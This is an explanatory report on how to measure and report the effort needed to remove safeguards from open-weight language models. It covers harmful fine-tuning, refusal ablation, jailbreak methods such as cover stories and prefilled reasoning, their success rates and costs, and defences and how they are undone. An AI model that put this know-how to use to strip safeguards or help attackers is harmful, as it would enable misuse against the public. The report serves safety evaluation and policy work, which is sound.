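# Measuring and Reporting How Easily Safeguards Can Be Removed from Open-Weight AI Models

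## What tamper resistance is and which numbers could describe it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output, and a large language model has billions of them. Openness comes in degrees, as the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* points out, since a developer may publish the weights but withhold documentation or attach a restrictive licence. The weights matter most here because nobody can recall them after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes. It adds that users with bad intentions can remove an open model's protections more easily than a closed model's. Open models also trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research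 Priorities*, a research agenda.

The usual protection is trained refusal. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on example conversations and human ratings until it declines requests for, say, bomb-making instructions. This behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model does, and more training can change it. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model's weights until its output resembles a comparatively small set of example answers to requests. Companies routinely fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as writing in a house style or handling medical questions. Fine-tuning has also come to need far fewer computing resources. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices that correct them. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this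 method cut the number of parameters to be trained by a factor of 10,000, to roughly 17.5 million, and the memory needed to a third.

Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards. Fine-tuning is the best-studied method. Others include refusal ablation, which edits the weights to suppress refusal without any training. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards by tampering while keeping the model useful. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at best make the work "sufficiently onerous". Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree and could be reported as a number, most naturally in the model card, system card or technical report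 that the developer publishes with the model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages covering intended uses, test results and caveats. They compared it to electronics datasheets, which list how a component performs under stated test conditions, and noted that machine learning had no standard stress tests.

Filters do not count towards tamper resistance because they are separate programs, which a user who runs the model at home can leave switched off. A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) counts these among the safeguards that depend on controlling where the model runs, and the company loses that control once the model is downloaded. Casper and colleagues still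 think filters are worth releasing alongside a model, since they help users who want them. But a test run with a filter in place does not show how the model behaves without it.

### Refusal and missing knowledge

Two safeguards can be built into a model's weights, and they fail in different ways. One is refusal, where the model could answer but declines. The other is missing knowledge, where the developer has kept hazardous material out of the training data or tried to erase the knowledge afterwards (unlearning), and the model has little hazardous information to provide even when it complies.

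Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without removing its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of eight chat models and applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. It still separated harmful from harmless requests in every version, including those that complied with most of the harmful ones.

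When a model lacks hazardous knowledge, an attacker's task is closer to teaching the model than to unlocking it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. They reported that the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The safeguard limits what the models can recall, but they could still use hazardous information when somebody pasted it into the prompt.

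For refusal, a common test is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built from 313 forbidden requests in six categories, among them violence, disinformation and illegal goods. A second language model grades each answer on whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

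The two quality grades run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse, with a 3 for specificity and a 5 for conviction, gets (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. A refusal gets 0, and so does compliant gibberish. The test exists because earlier work often counted every non-refusal as a success, including gibberish. When Souly and colleagues compared graders with human raters, matching refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 higher than the human scores on the 0-to-1 scale, while their own rubric gave scores 0.01 higher.

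StrongREJECT uses requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This keeps the test safe to publish, but it makes a high score weak evidence that a model could help with anything catastrophic. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the grader but wrote 1,111 new questions on biological, chemical and cyber attacks, because the existing sets leaned towards common crime.

The standard test of whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The conference version has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, breaks down as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The questions test knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or a precursor to it, so that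 the exam itself does not give attackers dangerous information. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into the steps a weapon requires.

Neither test can replace the other, because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still do very well on WMDP, whose questions are innocuous enough that models rarely decline them, and a compliant model may lack the relevant knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiply compliance rate by WMDP accuracy to get a rough estimate of what a malicious user could get out of a model. For a model that answers 60% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, the product is 0.03. If someone removes enough of the model's refusals that it complies with 95%, the product rises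 to 0.57, though the model has learned nothing new. The estimate is crude at the low end because guessing on a four-choice exam yields 25%, so a fully compliant model with no relevant knowledge would still score about 0.25.

### The candidate numbers

An evaluator can express tamper resistance as a figure for a model card in two ways. One is to fix the outcome, such as a certain harmfulness score, and count the training examples, training steps, GPU-hours or dollars needed to reach it. The other is to fix the effort and record the outcome as an attack success rate. With either method, an attack should count only if the model remains useful afterwards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for such tests, counts an attack only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge exam. Without such a limit, called a utility constraint, some attacked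 models get high harmfulness scores even though they are too damaged to help anyone.

*Harmful training examples* are the easiest unit to picture. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that 10 to 100 of them largely removed the refusals of the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat and the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models' developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training. The count shows how much material an attacker must gather, but not what the examples contain. The content matters a good deal, because ten hand-written examples with nothing overtly toxic in them also worked on both models. For refusal ablation, which involves no training, the count is zero.

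*Training steps* measure how long the attack runs. One step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Batch sizes vary, so a thousand steps in one paper may not match a thousand in another. A step count also depends partly on how the weights are scaled, even when the model's outputs are the same. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) took the unfiltered comparison model from *Deep Ignorance* and rescaled some of its weights in a way that leaves every output unchanged. The median number of steps an attack needed to reach 60% accuracy on its own training questions rose from 125 to 225. The filtered model, supposedly the more resistant one, had needed 150.

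A *GPU-hour* is one graphics processor running for one hour, so GPU-hours convert steps into machine time. The defender's filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 processors, or some 2,900 GPU-hours. For an attack, the figure indicates what hardware is needed, and it can show that a large number of steps takes little machine time. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The figure does not include the processor model, human labour or, unless the evaluator adds them, the hours spent on failed attempts.

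*Dollars* are the unit that readers outside the field will understand at once, but they are probably also the easiest to misread. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Qi and colleagues did the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. This thousandfold difference doesn't show how much weaker the second model was, because Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI's retail price to tune a closed model on ten examples through its service, whereas Lermen and colleagues paid for computing on a model of 70 billion parameters. Hardware prices also change from year to year, and a computing bill leaves out the time spent writing the training data and getting the attack to work.

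*Attack success rate after a fixed attack* is the share of harmful test requests that the altered model answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines it as the number of answers that a judge, usually another language model, labels unsafe, divided by the number of requests. If every model faces the same attack, the rates are easy to compare. They are weak evidence about attacks that the evaluator did not run, or ran with poorly chosen settings, so the rate needs to be reported with the attack suite (the fixed, versioned set of attacks) and the search budget (how many configurations the evaluator tried). It also needs to be reported with the model's compliance rate before the attack. Cao and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B with 0.7%.

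### Deliberate removal, accidental erosion and the people who need the figures

Safeguards can also weaken without an attacker, when nobody intends it, and this calls for a separate measurement. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, all 138 fine-tuned versions were trained on harmless data: general instructions, programming tasks, school mathematics and medical exam questions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, declined to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. It still declined after a short course of training on mathematics problems, but after the same amount of training on general instructions it began laying out a plan.

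Harmful compliance after customisation also depends partly on chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), harmful compliance typically shifted by 5 points and in one case by 26. A single percentage for "safety after customisation" would hide that spread. Accidental erosion can also help people who intend misuse. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a well-meaning company may publish its weakened model, which a malicious user can then get without spending anything.

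A business that adapts a model needs the erosion figure, given as a range over several runs and broken down by kind of training data, so that it knows when to retest its own version. Figures for the resources needed for a deliberate attack are of little use to it. A risk assessor, by contrast, needs to know who has the resources to remove the safeguards and what the resulting model could do for them. Dollars, GPU-hours and labour help answer the first question. Post-removal capability, meaning what the model can do in a dangerous field once it no longer refuses, helps answer the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* regards tests under malicious fine-tuning as necessary for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model, and adds that they remain uncommon.

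A regulator has to treat developers alike, so an attack success rate under one common attack suite suits it better than a cost that each company calculates in its own way. The developer releasing a model needs its figures before publication, because afterwards it can only warn people. Counts of training examples and steps work well enough when it compares two versions of one model internally under the same attack, because most of the problems with those units cancel out. The problem that Rosati and colleagues found remains, however, if the two versions scale their weights differently. Developers have published little of this information so far. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families and found tampering tests reported for one.

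### Comparability and durability

Numbers for different models are hard to compare, because at present even two results for the same model can conflict. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its harmful compliance never exceeded 1.4%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes low-rank fine-tuning of the same model on the same dataset and reports a substantial loss of safety. A different training recipe, set of test requests or judge could explain the gap, but a percentage alone on a model card would not show which. Hossain and colleagues find the same inconsistency across the field, with papers on defences using different attacks, assumptions and metrics.

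A measurement of tamper resistance can become outdated as removal techniques improve, because it reflects only the best attack tried so far. Downloaded weights stay as they were on the day of release, so the least effort known to remove their safeguards can only fall. Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that even the best defences withstand only around several hundred training steps when outsiders attack them.

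## What a measured removal cost can and cannot prove

Removal cost is the cost of the cheapest attack that works. An attack works if it meets two thresholds: the altered model must reach a harmfulness score of at least *h*, and it must lose no more than a share *d* of its general ability. In symbols,

$$C(h,d)=\min_{a}\{\text{cost}(a) : \text{harmfulness}(a)\ge h,\ \text{utility loss}(a)\le d\}$$

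where *a* ranges over every attack that anyone could carry out on the released weights, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The cost may be in dollars, GPU-hours or training steps, provided that the unit is the same for all attacks.

The definition has a precursor in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), which lets the defender set a maximum acceptable harmfulness and gives the attacker a limited number of training steps. A model has strong resistance if no amount of training pushes it past the maximum, and weak resistance if that takes more steps than the attacker has. Weak resistance is in effect a removal cost counted in steps. The paper also requires a defence to leave the model's general ability roughly intact, but that condition protects ordinary users of the defended model. The threshold *d* instead constrains the model's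 utility after the attack.

### Three attacks and three answers

Take an invented model on which an evaluator has tried three attacks.

| Attack | Cost | Harmfulness score | Loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $15 | 0.60 | 4% |
| B | $40 | 0.85 | 25% |
| C | $300 | 0.82 | 6% |

With *h* at 0.8 and *d* at 10%, the removal cost is $300, because A falls short on harmfulness and B does too much damage. If the evaluator tolerates a 30% loss of ability, B also qualifies and the cost drops to $40. If the evaluator keeps the limit at 10% but requires a harmfulness of only 0.5, A qualifies and the cost is $15. The highest cost is 20 times the lowest, even though the model and the three test runs are the same, and a developer could truthfully report any of the three costs.

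Sensible thresholds depend on the misuse. Somebody who wants abusive messages in bulk may not care that the model has lost a quarter of its score on a general-knowledge exam, while somebody who wants help with difficult laboratory work probably would. Stricter thresholds can only raise the measured cost or leave it unchanged, because they can only rule attacks out. At a harmfulness threshold of 0.9, none of the three attacks qualifies, so the evaluator has no cost to report. This shows only that these three attacks fell short, and another attack might still remove the safeguards, perhaps at low cost.

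The $300 figure is also provisional. Nobody can run every possible attack, so an evaluator runs a selection and reports the cost of the cheapest one that met both thresholds. An untested attack might meet them for less, so any measured removal cost is an upper bound on the true one. If someone later finds an attack that meets the thresholds for $90, the figure falls to $90, while a new attack that costs $500 leaves it at $300. The figure can rise only if something else changes, for instance if computing becomes more expensive or the evaluator finds that the judge scored gibberish as compliance in attack C.

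A low measured cost is therefore much more informative than a high one. If an evaluator has removed a model's safeguards for $40, no later research can show that removal costs more than that at the same prices and thresholds. A measured cost of $300 may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the evaluator didn't look very hard for a cheaper attack. If one model has a measured cost of $300 and another $40, the first may still have a true cost of $20, so the ranking is good evidence only if the evaluator searched equally hard on both. A developer testing its own model can get a more flattering figure by trying fewer attacks.

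### What a guarantee would have to cover

To prove that a model is hard to strip of its safeguards, a developer would need a lower bound, meaning a proof that no attack succeeds for less than a certain amount. Rosati and colleagues give this a formal version in their October 2026 paper on information removal, with effort counted in training steps. For an attack *a* on released weights θ, they define the loss hitting time as

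$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;a)=\inf\{t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after *t* steps of the attack. The loss, $\mathcal{L}$, measures how far the model's answers are from the ones the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the random parts of the attack, such as the order of the training examples. The hitting time is the first step at which this average falls to ε or below, and it is infinite if that never happens. In this definition, an attack consists of a choice of which weights to train, an optimizer (the rule for turning errors into weight changes) and the step sizes.

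A certificate is a number *B*, calculated from some property of the released weights, such that

$$B\le\inf_{a\in\mathcal{F}}\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;a)$$

for every attack in a family $\mathcal{F}$. If the family contains a single attack, Rosati and colleagues call the certificate attack-relative. If it contains many, the certificate must hold for the fastest of them, and they call it robust. The threshold ε does roughly the job of *h*, and they allow for a limit like *d* by counting only attacks that keep the model useful. Their count begins after any preparation of the weights, so a certificate about computing costs would need to add the cost of that preparation.

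A guarantee that holds only against particular attacks can be very narrow. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines an immunized model for an attacker who uses linear probing, which trains a new final layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Someone who downloads a language model can train all its weights instead. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a defence that stops harmful training examples from changing the weights. The protection can last as long as every harmful example is blocked, but it fails when some get through, and the attacker chooses which examples to use.

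### Why identical models can train at different speeds

Even for a single attack, the number of steps depends partly on how the weights are scaled, as the rescaled *Deep Ignorance* model showed. This is because many different combinations of weights produce the same outputs, but each step of gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, moves every weight in proportion to how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.

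A toy model with two weights shows the effect. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. It returns the input unchanged with weights of 1 and 1, and also with weights of 2 and 0.5, so nobody could tell these two versions apart by using them. An attacker who wants the model to double its input trains both versions with the loss ½(product − 2)² and a step size of 0.1. One step takes the first version's weights to 1.1 and 1.1, whose product is 1.21. In the second version, the model multiplies the smaller weight by 2, so changing that weight has twice the effect it would have in the first version, and gradient descent moves it further. The weights become 2.05 and 0.7, whose product is 1.435. The first version has covered 21% of the distance to the target, and the second about 44%.

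Rewriting the weights can also disrupt an attack. Weights of 10 and 0.1 again return the input unchanged, but the same training step raises their product to about 11, far beyond the target of 2. The attacker would have to use much smaller steps.

More generally, Rosati and colleagues show that if someone multiplies one group of weights by α and divides another by α without changing the outputs, gradient descent behaves as if the first group had a step size α² times smaller and the second a step size α² times larger. Many neural networks allow this kind of rescaling. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) gives the standard example. In a network with ReLU activations (which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero), multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves the outputs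 unchanged. Language models allow similar rescaling in attention, the mechanism that relates the words of a text to one another, because two of its sets of weights affect the result only through their product. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues had already shown in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), which is about why trained networks work on new data rather than about attacks, that rewriting a function's parameters can make its loss surface steeper or flatter almost at will.

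Researchers also use this freedom to speed up ordinary training, through a technique called teleportation. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) describes it as jumping to weights with the same or a lower loss but the largest possible gradient, then continuing training from there. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*, found that this speeds up both the next few steps and training as a whole. An attacker could presumably use the same technique.

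The differences can be large. Rosati and colleagues rewrote a 14-million-parameter language model in several ways without changing its outputs, then trained each version to memorise the same 128 random associations in the same order. Six of these versions needed between 865 and 1,825 steps to reach the same loss. However, the task was harmless and the model was tiny.

If a developer calculates a certificate's *B* from a property that doesn't change when someone rewrites the weights in this way, all the rewritten versions get the same *B*. *B* therefore cannot be higher than the shortest hitting time among them. The certificate could still be useful if that shortest time were long.

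### Removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

The amount of information a model contains about a hazardous subject is one property that doesn't change, and it is a natural candidate for a certificate. After perfect filtering or unlearning, one might expect an attacker to have to teach the model the subject from the beginning. Rosati and colleagues tested this expectation mathematically using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when it reveals nothing.

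They applied the measure in two ways. For filtering, they asked how much the finished weights reveal about the particular harmful dataset that the developer left out. The result is zero because the training never used that dataset. For unlearning, they asked how much the model's internal representation of a question reveals about the correct answer. Zero is a demanding standard here, because it means that no method of reading the representation could predict the answer better than guessing from how common each answer was.

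A model can meet both standards and still regain a harmful ability in one training step. In a construction by Rosati and colleagues, the input is either +1 or −1, and the task is to return it. The model multiplies the input by a single weight, which is 0 at release, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. For any set of harmful training examples, the loss is ½(weight − 1)². The gradient at 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 moves the weight to 1, and every answer is then correct. The same update can leave a separate set of weights for harmless tasks unchanged, so the attack need not reduce general ability. A certificate that depends only on information must hold for this model too, so at zero information it cannot guarantee that an attack takes more than one step.

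The input already contains what the task requires, so the model only has to learn to pass it on. A large language model trained without hazardous documents may be in a somewhat similar position, because it has learned to read and reason from harmless text, including science that overlaps with the hazardous subject.

Models with the same information about a task can also have different recovery times. Suppose the model now multiplies its input by two weights in turn. With weights of 0 and 1, it outputs 0 and recovers in one step, as before. With weights of 0 and 0, it also outputs 0, but both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. Neither model contains any information about the task, yet their hitting times are one step and infinity. The infinite hitting time is attack-relative, because an attacker could restart training by changing the weights slightly in almost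 any way.

Rosati and colleagues then built such zero-information models by attaching a small trainable part, which sorts news articles by topic, to a real language model with 160 million parameters. They released fourteen versions that had identical outputs and differed only in how strongly the signal from the language model reached the trainable part. At full strength, recovery to 70% accuracy took a median of one step. At a fiftieth of full strength, the median was 306 steps, and at still lower strengths no run reached 70% within the 500-step budget. An evaluator using a fixed attack would have called those lowest-strength versions highly resistant. Yet for every strength above zero, a suitably larger step size restores the original fast recovery exactly.

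Training order can also affect how long recovery takes. In another of their constructions, a model with one weight is trained on a single harmful example among many harmless ones. Later harmless examples shrink the harmful example's effect on the weight but never change the weight's sign, which is enough to reveal the harmful example's label. The weight therefore holds the same information wherever the harmful example came in the sequence, but recovery can take longer if that example came early.

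These results concern only what a certificate can promise. They disprove a universal guarantee with one counterexample, a model with a single weight and ideal conditions for learning. They don't show that a filtered model with billions of weights would recover in one step, or even quickly, and Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning may still slow attackers down. One of their experiments also suggests this. They taught a small language model to classify news and then erased its ability to tell world news from business news. Recovery took 252 steps on average, against 75 for a copy that had never learned the task, although that copy was also much worse at the other topics. But in the one run where they rewrote the erased model's weights without changing its outputs, recovery fell from 280 steps to 25. Rewriting also sped up the attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model.

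So the theorems do not rule out that filtering can work, or that a certificate could combine it with limits on the attack. Such a certificate would have to bound how much progress any permitted attack could make from start to finish. That progress depends on the step sizes, the shape of the loss surface and how both change during training, which a measurement of the weights at release does not determine.

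### Guarantees that constrain the attack

Some of the same researchers have tried to supply guarantees of this kind. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) presents a defence that rewrites a model's weights to make the loss surface extremely steep in some directions. The model's outputs stay the same, but an attacker's usual training steps now overshoot, as they did with the weights of 10 and 0.1, and steps small enough not to overshoot achieve almost nothing. The main analysis covers first-order optimizers, which use only gradients, and an extension covers second-order ones, which also use estimates of curvature. The analysis assumes that the attacker trains the network in the form the developer released. It excludes attackers with the budget to train a model from scratch, or to distill the released one by training a new model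 to imitate its answers.

Within those limits the defence did well. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology, ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy on the biology part of WMDP back to 60% in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the step size. With the strongest version of the defence, training wrecked the model at all five step sizes and in all three repetitions. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count a wrecked model as a success for the defender. This fits the definition of removal cost, since such an attack would fail the utility constraint. The defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is a serious drawback for an open-weight model. The October paper cites a July 2026 companion on controlling curvature only for particular kinds of data.

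The guarantee fails against an attacker who knows about the defence. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that such an attacker can restore fast training by enlarging the network, using resources that grow only linearly with the network's size. They tried this on a 360-million-parameter model that, without the defence, lost its refusals within 10 training steps. Undoing the strongest version they tested, which had seemed to make the attack impossible, raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. They conclude that this class of defences can help against accidental loss of safeguards and against attackers with little skill or computing power, but offers no security against well-resourced attackers.

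Such defences also face a mathematical objection, which Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, raised in November against the approach of Zheng, Bai and colleagues. That approach relies on the condition number, the ratio between the greatest and the least curvature of the loss surface. A classical theorem gives an upper limit on how far from its goal training can still be after a given number of steps, and a high condition number makes this limit shrink slowly. But training may still reach its goal much sooner than the limit implies. The step counts that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues take from optimization theory are similar worst-case guarantees, so the case for their defence seems to rest more on the experiments than on the formulas.

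Nguyen and colleagues derived the kind of bound a defender needs, a minimum on the loss remaining after a given number of training steps. It depends on the gradients as well as the condition number, because training can be fast even when the condition number is high if the slope at the starting point is steep. In a test where a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 24% of answers were harmful without a defence. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20%, flattening the slope alone to 10%, and doing both to 4%.

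The bound rests on strong assumptions. The loss surface must be bowl-shaped, with curvature that stays between two positive limits, and every training step must use the attacker's whole dataset. The loss surfaces of large language models are not bowl-shaped, and real fine-tuning uses small random batches, a case Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work. The bound also depends on the gradient sizes during the attack, which a developer cannot know at release.

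Nguyen and colleagues' tests on an open-weight model show how much a result can depend on the length of the attacker's training run. They trained a defended Llama-2-7B on only harmful examples. After 5 passes through the data, 1% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful. The share rose to 27% after 20 passes and 52.5% after 100, close to the roughly 55% that two older defences reached. They therefore describe their method as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

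## Experiments that put a price on removal

Three papers published in October 2023 measured the effort needed to remove safeguards. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on small sets of harmful examples. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did much the same to eight open-weight chat models from five organizations. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) used what had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) studied that model's successor, Llama 3. All four studies used fine-tuning, and Volkov also tried refusal ablation.

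| Study | Model | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 10 examples, under $0.20 | Harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 examples, 5 training steps | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 examples, 1 GPU-hour | Harmful requests answered rose from 0% to 99.5% |
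| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | One GPU, under $200 | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
| Volkov | Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes on one GPU, under $0.50 | Attack success on chemical and biological requests rose from 3.6% to 96.4% |
| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes on one GPU, under $2.50 | Attack success on the same requests rose from 7.1% to 96.4% |

The percentages are not directly comparable across studies. Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues report 80.0% harmful answers and Yang and colleagues report 98.5%. Qi and colleagues tested 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the top grade of five. Yang and colleagues checked for refusals, by rule and then by hand, on 200 requests about illegal activity, hate speech and malware.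 The training runs also differed, so the stricter judge may explain only part of the gap.

The number of training examples is informative mainly when a study varies it. Qi and colleagues brought Llama-2-7b-Chat to 50.0% with 10 examples and 80.3% with 50, and using 100 did not raise it further. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 13-billion-parameter version, with 93.0% at 50 examples, 99.5% at 100 and 100% at 500. A model card that gave only "100 examples" would not show that 50 work nearly as well. Yang and colleagues trained only on English data, yet the altered model also answered 98.5% of the test requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French, so an attacker would not have to retrain the model for each language.

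The $200 that Lermen and colleagues report is an upper limit that covers both generating the training data and renting the GPU. Fine-tuning cut refusals on a set of 783 requests from 744 to 5. But the unmodified Llama 2-Chat models refused only 35 to 55% of requests when the researchers added a simple prompting trick, so an attacker who could tolerate frequent refusals did not need to pay for fine-tuning.

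### When the choice of exam decides whether an attack counts

The studies also checked whether the altered models were still useful. Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 62% on MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge exam, before Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned it and 63% afterward. Llama-2-13B-Chat's average score across six tests of ability fell from 55.8 to 55.1 in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

Volkov's results for Llama 3 8B are less uniform. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a shortened MMLU from 58.0% to 57.5%, a relative loss of 1%, and its score on a shortened test of school mathematics from 76.0% to 67.6%, a relative loss of 11%. Under a utility constraint of one tenth, the 50-cent attack would therefore count as a success on MMLU but a failure on the mathematics test. Some of the loss may be noise, since the shortened tests only approximate the full ones. The larger Llama 3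 lost 5% on mathematics. With refusal ablation, the 8B model lost only 6% on mathematics, which suggests that an evaluator who cared about mathematics could have found an attack that still met the constraint.

Volkov also warns that the attack success rate in these tests can count gibberish as a success. The paper says the answers look reasonable to the naked eye but leaves a proper comparison of their quality to a later version. The two Llama 3 prices are therefore good evidence of what it costs to remove refusals, but much weaker evidence of what it costs to get competent harmful help.

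### Cheaper at a given level of ability

Volkov puts the computing needed for removal at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov extrapolated the 2022 figure from instruction training, not from a removal. Another group had spent 24 GPU-hours teaching the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to follow instructions, and Volkov scaled that up to the 65-billion-parameter version, which gives about 223 GPU-hours.

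The comparison is also between models of similar ability but different size, since Llama 3 8B scores about as well as LLaMA 65B on MMLU with about an eighth of the parameters. If training time grows in proportion to size, using the smaller model would cut it about eightfold even without better removal techniques. The techniques improved too. Volkov's two newer methods cut the time from 5 minutes to 1 for the small Llama 3 and from 45 minutes to 30 for the large one, and Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025.

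Part of the drop from $200 to $2.50 comes from counting different costs. One of Volkov's two training sets, with about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, came from Lermen and colleagues, who had included the cost of generating their data. Volkov already had the data and counted only the cost of the GPU.

### The GLM-5.3 experiment

The price of removing safeguards from the most capable open model, whatever its size, has not fallen steadily. The Chinese company Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) analyzed it for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on flaws in software) on its own, and wrote that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". In simulated tests, simple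 techniques got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the analysis, reports that the Anthropic team spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, removing the model's safeguards with refusal ablation. The model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests fell from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, and its performance on science questions did not drop. Vonk adds that, according to a footnote in the analysis, a team with previous experience would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

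Somebody carried out the $4,400 removal, so that figure is a demonstrated upper bound on the cost at those prices and thresholds. The $1,200 figure is an estimate of what another team would need, and it would become a demonstrated bound only if such a team removed the safeguards for that amount. If a model card reported the $1,200 without saying it was an estimate, readers could mistake it for a measured cost.

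Vonk also gives the success rates of the methods behind the 64% to 100% range. Anthropic ran each variant 50 times. A cover story in the prompt worked in 64% of attempts, writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it worked in 92%, and refusal ablation worked every time. The first two methods are not tampering, because they leave the weights unchanged, but they cost almost nothing and an attacker would compare them with tampering. If attempts were independent, using the cover story three times would give about a 95% chance of at least one compliant answer. Removal is worth $4,400 mainly to people who want the model to work for hours without refusing, or who want to run it at scale.

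The model they would get is unusually capable. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts at known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users because of such abilities. The $2.50 cost of removing Llama 3's safeguards was arguably less worrying than the $4,400 cost for GLM-5.3, because Llama 3 without safeguards was much less capable.

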